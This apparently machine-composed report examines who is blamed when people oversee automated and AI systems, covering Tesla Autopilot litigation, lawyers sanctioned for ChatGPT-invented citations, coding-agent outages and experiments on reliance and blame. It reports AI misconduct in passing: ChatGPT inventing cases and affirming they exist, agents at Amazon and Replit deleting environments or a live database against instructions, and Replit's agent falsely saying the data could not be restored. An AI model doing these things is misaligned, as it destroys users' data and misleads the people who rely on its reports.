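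NHTSA used those figures as evidence against the product, though they could also support a case against the drivers. The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks even though they were not supervising the car. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer and switched its steering off if they persisted, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

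In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have moved the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. "Failure to intervene" is the wrong description of these cases, because the driver had apparently already taken over the steering.

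NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that weak checks on driver attention, combined with a system that did so much of the driving, led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had by then recalled about two million vehicles to change the software's controls and warnings, accepting that the existing controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars with the new software. When NHTSA covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when the old and new software began to give warnings.

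### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

McGee had pressed the accelerator, which took the car above the 45 mph set on its cruise control. He said the car gave him no warning. Much of the dispute concerned what the car should have done after he overrode the cruise control (CleanTechnica, 2025). The system had detected obstacles, including a pedestrian, according to a case brief by Quimbee, a legal education company.

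Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025) and asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused on the main claims. McGee had admitted that he was not driving safely, but Bloom thought this did not settle whether he alone was to blame, especially as he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025). She also let the claim of inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen. McGee's mistaken belief about the car could therefore be evidence against Tesla.

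In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are its third of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four fifths of what Tesla owes. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the amount depends on the jury's view of Tesla's conduct and would not shrink in proportion if Tesla's share of the fault were smaller.

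Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief arguing that a company should not face punishment when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

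The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but that an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the car. Without that data, the jury would have had to rely more on the memory of the driver, who had been looking at the floor. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" conduct in the litigation.

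One verdict is also a poor guide to how juries generally divide fault. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury assigned Tesla no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had neither bought the car nor agreed to supervise it.

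### Lawyers who signed invented citations

A lawyer checking an AI's draft has far more time to catch a mistake than a driver does. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief for Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. The chatbot supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited.

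Avianca's lawyers told the court in March that they could not find several of the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. When the judge ordered the firm to produce the decisions, the two lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented. Schwartz later said that he had not realised the chatbot could make up cases.

In June, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role". He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after they were warned.

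Other courts have given similar reasons for holding the signer responsible. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the decisions they cite, which would confirm that they exist. Lawyers already had this duty when a junior colleague did the work, so it did not depend on how well they understood AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to act, because guidance alone had not prevented filings that cited nonexistent cases. In a California insurance case that year, a court-appointed official ordered two firms to pay about $31,100 but did not penalise the individual lawyers.

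Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025, when he was finding two or three new ones a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and had no professional training in checking citations.

### Coding agents and disputed errors

Courts and regulators can demand evidence, but there is normally no public investigation when a coding agent damages a company's systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Citing four people familiar with the matter, it said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

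Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that the interruption affected only one region and one service, which customers use to examine their costs.

The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive step and loose permissions can let it carry that step out. But "user error" could refer to the engineer who ran the agent or to whoever set the permissions, who may have been someone else. Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the engineer's employer. The engineer has not given a public account, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether a prompt appeared, what it displayed or how long the engineer had to react. There is reasonably good sourcing for the claim that the outage involved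 an AI agent, but not for the claim that someone carelessly approved the agent's actions.

Replit, which makes another coding agent, responded differently in July 2025. Its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had rightly and repeatedly told it to make no changes, but nothing in the product enforced that instruction. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the product would separate test databases from live ones.

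Official findings have also not been published on a far graver case, the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Accounts differ on what part AI and human checking played. Until the findings are public, we can't conclude from the strike how well people checked the AI's work.

### What the people could have done

The better-documented cases differ in how much the person could do about the error.

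| | Time to act | Means of checking | Duty | Control over the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez (Uber) | 2 to 4 seconds | Watching the road | Paid and trained to monitor | None |
| McGee (Tesla) | Seconds | Watching the road | Every driver's duty | None, though he chose when to use Autopilot |
| Schwartz and LoDuca (ChatGPT) | Days before filing, then weeks after the warning | Looking up each case | Professional duty, confirmed by a signature | None over ChatGPT, but full control over how they used it |
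| Amazon's engineer (Kiro) | Not public | Not public | Employee's duty | Unclear, but Amazon controlled both the tool and the permissions |

The lawyers had the most time, the easiest check and a formal warning, so they had by far the weakest excuse. Yet they received a small fine, while Vasquez was charged with homicide, mainly because the harm was greater. Across these cases, the people who could most easily have caught the error generally received the lighter penalties.

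Vasquez and McGee both looked away from the road, but they had different reasons for trusting the car. Vasquez knew the system was experimental, and Uber had taught her about its limits. McGee had bought a finished product whose name suggested that it could drive. He was mistaken to believe that it could, and a careful owner would probably have known better, but Tesla had more influence over his belief than Uber had over Vasquez's decision to watch television.

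Because people had so little time to intervene, the decisions that mattered most were often made before the emergency. Once Vasquez had looked away for four seconds, she could no longer brake in time to prevent the crash. She could have put the phone away before setting off, and Uber could have kept a second person in the car. Whoever gave Amazon's engineer such broad permissions may have had a better chance to prevent the outage than the engineer did while the agent was running.

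### Knowing how it ended

Investigators, judges and jurors know the outcome before they ask whether someone should have foreseen it. In a 1975 study of hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people thought the outcome they were given had been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

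Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight on judgements of negligence in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. Others received the same information and also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. More than half of them judged the city negligent. An instruction warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

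Four nights after the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the same SUV at 5 mph towards a colleague standing with a bicycle near the crash site. The officer knew where to look and could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more careful, because it allows for the curve and for where drivers normally look. But it still assumes that the operator was attentive at that moment, on a loop she had already completed 73 times, and the NTSB describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car, but that doesn't establish how many operators would have been attentive. Still, this operator was streaming a television show, which is a much worse lapse than letting her mind wander.

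The outcome also changes how serious a lapse appears. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. That was over five times as long as the glance before Herzberg's death, but no one was crossing the road at the time, and the lapse went unnoticed.

Hindsight can be unfair to companies as well. Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, and the danger is easier to see now than it was in 2017. It is fairer to judge people on what they knew beforehand. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it knew before the fatal crash that operators could become distracted. The lawyers in New York likewise had Avianca's written warning.

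### The errors that people caught

Accident records leave out most cases in which a person intervened successfully. Suppose drivers using a system meet 10,000 hazards that it can't handle, and intervene in time for 9,900 of them. The other 100 end in crashes, and investigators find that nearly all of those drivers were inattentive. If drivers had met only 200 hazards and missed half, the records would contain the same 100 crashes. Nobody could tell from the crashes alone whether drivers catch 99% of these hazards or 50%.

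NHTSA's data was incomplete even for crashes, because Tesla's cars generally reported a crash automatically only if it set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between manufacturers. Its timing figures are good evidence that many drivers in these crashes had time to react, but they can't show how often drivers in general fail to react.

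Court cases go through further selection. Most lawsuits over Tesla crashes have ended in dismissal or settlement, so the few that reach a jury are unusual. Charlotin's database contains only invented citations that a judge or an opponent noticed, so it omits those that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has found. Incidents with coding agents often become known because the user writes about them, and an engineer who refuses a destructive command has little reason to do so.

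Whether a successful intervention gets reported can depend on chance, as one of Uber's own records shows. Before the Tempe crash, another operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The incident is in the NTSB's report because the parked car was damaged. If the operator had avoided that car too, the incident would not have been in the list of crashes. Companies can choose to record successful interventions, since Uber's tablets prompted operators to mark whether each takeover was critical. The number of such interventions would help investigators judge how unusual a failure was.

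## Experiments on who gets blamed when a human and an AI both fail

Real accidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which facts led a jury or a prosecutor to blame the person. Experimenters can change one fact, such as whether the overseer had a choice, and keep the rest of the story the same. They can measure felt responsibility (how responsible overseers consider themselves) and attributed responsibility (how responsible others consider them). They can't measure deserved responsibility this way, because it depends on what the overseer did, knew and could control. The three can differ, as when a train driver feels guilty for years about a death that no driver could have prevented, even though everyone tells him he did nothing wrong.

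### How responsible overseers feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos, with a sound 30 seconds into each one that signalled an emergency, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six actions appeared, and the person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, some actions looked sensible but all of them led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

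People who had only one available action felt less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Among people who had a choice, the number of options made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups, so the one-action group did not shift responsibility to the developer. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not differ either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

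The restrictions were supposed to make the flights safer. People with one action made better and faster decisions, but people with two or four actions were no more accurate than people with all six. This is surprising, because someone who guesses should do better with fewer options. Perhaps the AI mostly removed actions that people would have rejected anyway.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In their experiment, however, accuracy improved only when no meaningful choice remained. Participants could still reject every action, but this could not resolve the emergency, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers therefore ask whether to require human oversight when the person adds little to safety and doesn't feel responsible for the result. They also warn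 that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", which give the person something to click but no way to prevent harm.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the crash in the final emergency, yet people with several options felt more responsible for it than people with only one. Their sense of responsibility apparently depended on how much choice they seemed to have rather than how much control they had. Their earlier results may also have influenced them, since the one-action group had made fewer mistakes in the first nine emergencies. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, so professional overseers might feel differently.

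Everyone in the drone experiment worked with an AI, whereas *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared people paired with an AI with people paired with a human colleague. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminatory lending, but participants did not learn which member caused it.

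In the first experiment, participants imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They averaged 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. In the other experiments, the gap was between 9 and 14 points, whether participants judged themselves or someone else. Participants in the second experiment saw the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the gap.

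Working with an AI therefore made people take more responsibility in the bank stories, while a restrictive AI made them feel less responsible for the drone. These results are compatible if people judge someone's responsibility by how free that person seems to have been to act differently. The bank employee seemed freer than the software, but the drone overseer had only one available action and did not seem free at all. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and their participants only imagined making a mistake. Someone facing dismissal over a real mistake might be more willing to blame the AI.

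### Drivers and automated cars

Awad et al. (2020) ran five studies of how people judge the overseer, using stories about cars with two drivers. One drove, while the other monitored and could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian.

In some stories, the car was on a safe course until the monitor wrongly steered it into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the monitor about as much when it was a machine as when it was a human. In other stories, as in the Tempe crash, the main driver kept the car on a fatal course and the monitor failed to intervene. When a human and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the human more, although both had made a mistake.

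In the first study, with 786 people, ratings of blame and causal responsibility averaged about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale for the human than for the machine. For participants, "the machine" meant either the car or the company that designed it. A machine that drove the car received less blame when its monitor was human (57 points) than when its monitor was also a machine (68 points), although it behaved identically in both cases.

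The gap between human and machine was much smaller in some of the later studies. It was about 11 points among 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points among 2,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, who read the same kind of article. The 2.6-point gap was statistically significant but too small to suggest that the general public strongly favours the machine.

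Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the human and the machine fail, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. Their studies are stronger evidence that a human monitor reduces the blame placed on the machine than that the public is heavily biased against drivers. Their participants could also give both the human and the machine a high blame score, whereas a jury usually has to divide 100% of the fault, as the Florida jury did when it assigned Tesla a third.

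### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

In driving scenarios, the human and the machine usually both fail. A doctor can fail by accepting an AI's mistake, but also by rejecting its correct advice. Mock-juror experiments suggest that people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting correct advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants considered the radiologists more culpable if an AI had found it. Bernstein said that missing something an AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in the same line of research, mock jurors were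 less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with it.

Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also reduced the blame. Suppose an AI flags 100 brain scans as abnormal and only ten contain a bleed. A radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right, but a juror who hears about one correct flag can't know that without the error rate.

In a follow-up published in March 2026, the researchers gave 282 people a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist examined it both before and after seeing the result.

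*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. Jurors may reasonably have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, although it also meant that the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. The experiment can't show whether the second reading itself mattered or only that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

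Experiments on treatment decisions examine how people judge a doctor who follows bad AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

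In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts rather than juries. Higher ratings in this table mean people found the decision more reasonable.

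| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, people were hardest on a doctor who rejected the AI's advice when it recommended the standard dose, because that doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, people gave fairly similar ratings to doctors who followed the advice and doctors who rejected it, even though those who rejected it were giving standard care.

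As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI's advice was wrong for the patient in both cases where the doctor followed it. People therefore at least partly excused overreliance. Among American adults, the advantage of following standard advice over rejecting it fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also used different survey panels.

Doctors who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow an AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the double-reading study, told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". He said patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. If he is right, blaming people for overruling an AI could discourage the independent judgement that oversight depends on. However, these experiments measured the judgements of jurors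 and experts, not whether those judgements change how doctors behave.

### Users of AI agents

There is less research on blame for AI agents' mistakes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave each of 199 American mock jurors two stories about harm involving generative AI. In one, an AI deleted business data without asking anyone. The man who lost the data had ignored two emails recommending backups.

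Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (here, the company supplying it). About 36% gave some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three participants gave identical answers the first time to a story about a leaked manuscript, but moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

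| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more, deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was rescaling, as in the third row of the table. By a stricter measure that allows for rescaling, the victim's or user's share still rose in 26 of 95 answers (27%). In the data-loss story, participants ended up assigning an average of 41% of the fault to the man who had lost his data.

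People can disagree about how much of the AI's share of the blame should go to its deployer. If an AI is like an employee, the deployer should take all of that share. But the last participant in the table reduced the deployer's share by ten points without learning anything new about the deployer's conduct, which is hard to justify on any view.

The agent in the data-loss story never asked for permission, so these jurors did not have to judge a user who had clicked "allow". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to testing how much a user's instruction matters. In some versions of its story, one party told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether human or AI. A user who sets a harmless goal may therefore escape much of the blame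 when an agent chooses a harmful method. A user who approved that method would presumably take on some of that blame.

People also blame users for giving poor instructions. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants reacted to scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards someone. Many asked why the person had not shut the AI down or switched to another one. A more experienced user complained that the person "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the programmer.

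None of these experiments varied what an approval prompt displayed or how many harmless requests the user had already answered, and none told jurors about automation bias. Jurors might be more forgiving if they knew that most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study had approved a dangerous command. But general warnings may do little, since Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction about hindsight made no significant difference. The AI's error rate may have helped the radiologists by giving jurors a specific reason to think overruling the AI was sensible.

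### What popular blame can show

Experiments with mock jurors give lawyers and companies some idea of how a case or a scandal might go. Settlements also depend partly on what both sides expect a jury to do. But mock jurors usually answer alone after reading a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other. Blame is also an imperfect guide to who people think should pay. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2023 that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

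People are fairly consistent in judging who is more at fault, but less so in judging how much fault each party bears. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When one party ranked higher than another on these answers, participants gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. Two parties with identical answers got shares of fault within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. A jury's view of who was more at fault may therefore be easier to defend than the exact percentages it assigns.

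The percentages of fault that people assign can also depend on the consequences. In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned that a victim with 50% of the fault would get no compensation. One of them reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Such changes were rare. Across all the rules that could cut off or greatly increase a payment, answers crossed the rule's threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule.

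Surveys can't settle whether overseers deserve blame, even when most respondents consistently blame them. If 75% of people blame a radiologist for missing a bleed, that doesn't establish whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that an abnormality can become obvious even to lay jurors once someone points it out. An AI's correct flag may have the same effect. A seeded-error test on other radiologists could measure how visible the bleed was before it was flagged.

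## Trials of measures meant to make human review work

Punishing a radiologist for missing a bleed that most others would also have missed does little to protect the next patient. Employers and AI companies can instead explain the AI's answers to reviewers, make them think before accepting an answer, warn or train them, monitor their attention, or plant test errors among the real cases.

Several of these measures reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so trials should measure both. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

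### Explaining the answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that showing people an AI's reasons makes bad ones easier to notice. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so nobody could earn the top bonuses just by copying it.

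Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews did not follow this pattern, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see and people learned to trust it less.

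The researchers also tried presenting arguments for two different answers whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the benefit of checking an AI's answer against the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but not in easy ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow.

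A small experiment with a more recent language model fits this account. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the errors, while those who also saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5%. The explanations also raised acceptance of correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

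On visual puzzles, however, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. This was the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. It is harder to check a paragraph about shapes against a picture than a written argument against a written question. Each group had only 20 people, so all these percentages are imprecise.

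Reviewers have almost no way to check some predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Participants received a few facts, such as how many hours the student studied, but these weren't enough to determine the answer, even with a good explanation. Explanations from GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

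Explanations can also sway people on matters of opinion. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its reasons. People followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons, but only on criteria that called for judgement. The reasons made no difference on criteria that facts could settle.

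Two later accounts of this experiment differ on whether the explanations did any harm. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that people with either kind of AI help did better than people without it, and that explanations added no improvement. A newer version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, finds that only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and that explanations led people to reject more entries that an expert panel would have passed. In both accounts, the explanations made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

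A reviewer may also prefer not to know why an AI made its prediction. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied people who used an AI to decide on loans. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Explanations can therefore reveal a fault that accuracy figures hide, but only if the reviewer is willing to read them.

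### Showing sources and uncertainty

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources together. The study gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions and a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
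| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone reduced overreliance by ten percentage points without increasing underreliance, but adding an explanation undid most of that improvement.

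More than half of the participants (189) never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. Opening sources roughly doubled the time spent on a question. The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which is not always true of links a chatbot supplies. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if the links were invented.

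An AI product can also show how sure the model is. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. They compared this with adding a disclaimer that told people to verify the advice, and with giving the reasoning but leaving out the final answer. About 400 people answered LSAT questions before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could calculate the same reliance ratios as Schemmer and colleagues. The table restates those ratios as error rates.

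| Design | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seemed to reject correct advice more often, although that increase could have been due to chance. They took longer and rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful. In a second task, estimating how many objects were in a picture, none of the designs improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

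Uncertainty displays can't help with mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models still can't express their uncertainty reliably. A reviewer who learns to check only the words highlighted as uncertain may read the rest even less closely.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

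When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

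Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, these averages imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI was wrong once in a hundred answers, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 5 points. It could still be worthwhile if missing an error did far more damage than rejecting a correct answer.

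Participants also tended to like and trust least the designs that most reduced overreliance. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking made significantly more correct decisions when the AI was wrong. A company that adopts cognitive forcing may therefore annoy its customers and help mainly those who were already inclined to check.

Later trials had similar difficulties. Bo's experiment used a form of cognitive forcing by leaving out the final answer. This made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it didn't clearly improve their decisions overall. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan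 before seeing the AI's result, so hospitals may have a legal reason to adopt this order even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Warnings and training

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a one-sentence disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. People read the advice about as quickly with the disclaimer as without it. But each person answered only two LSAT questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. They expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, a group that doesn't include programmers who see the same warning fifty times a day.

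Training has a mixed record. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some students about automation bias and the errors it causes. These students made fewer commission errors (following wrong advice) but just as many omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). This makes sense, because knowing that advice may be wrong doesn't help people notice a problem when the system gives no advice.

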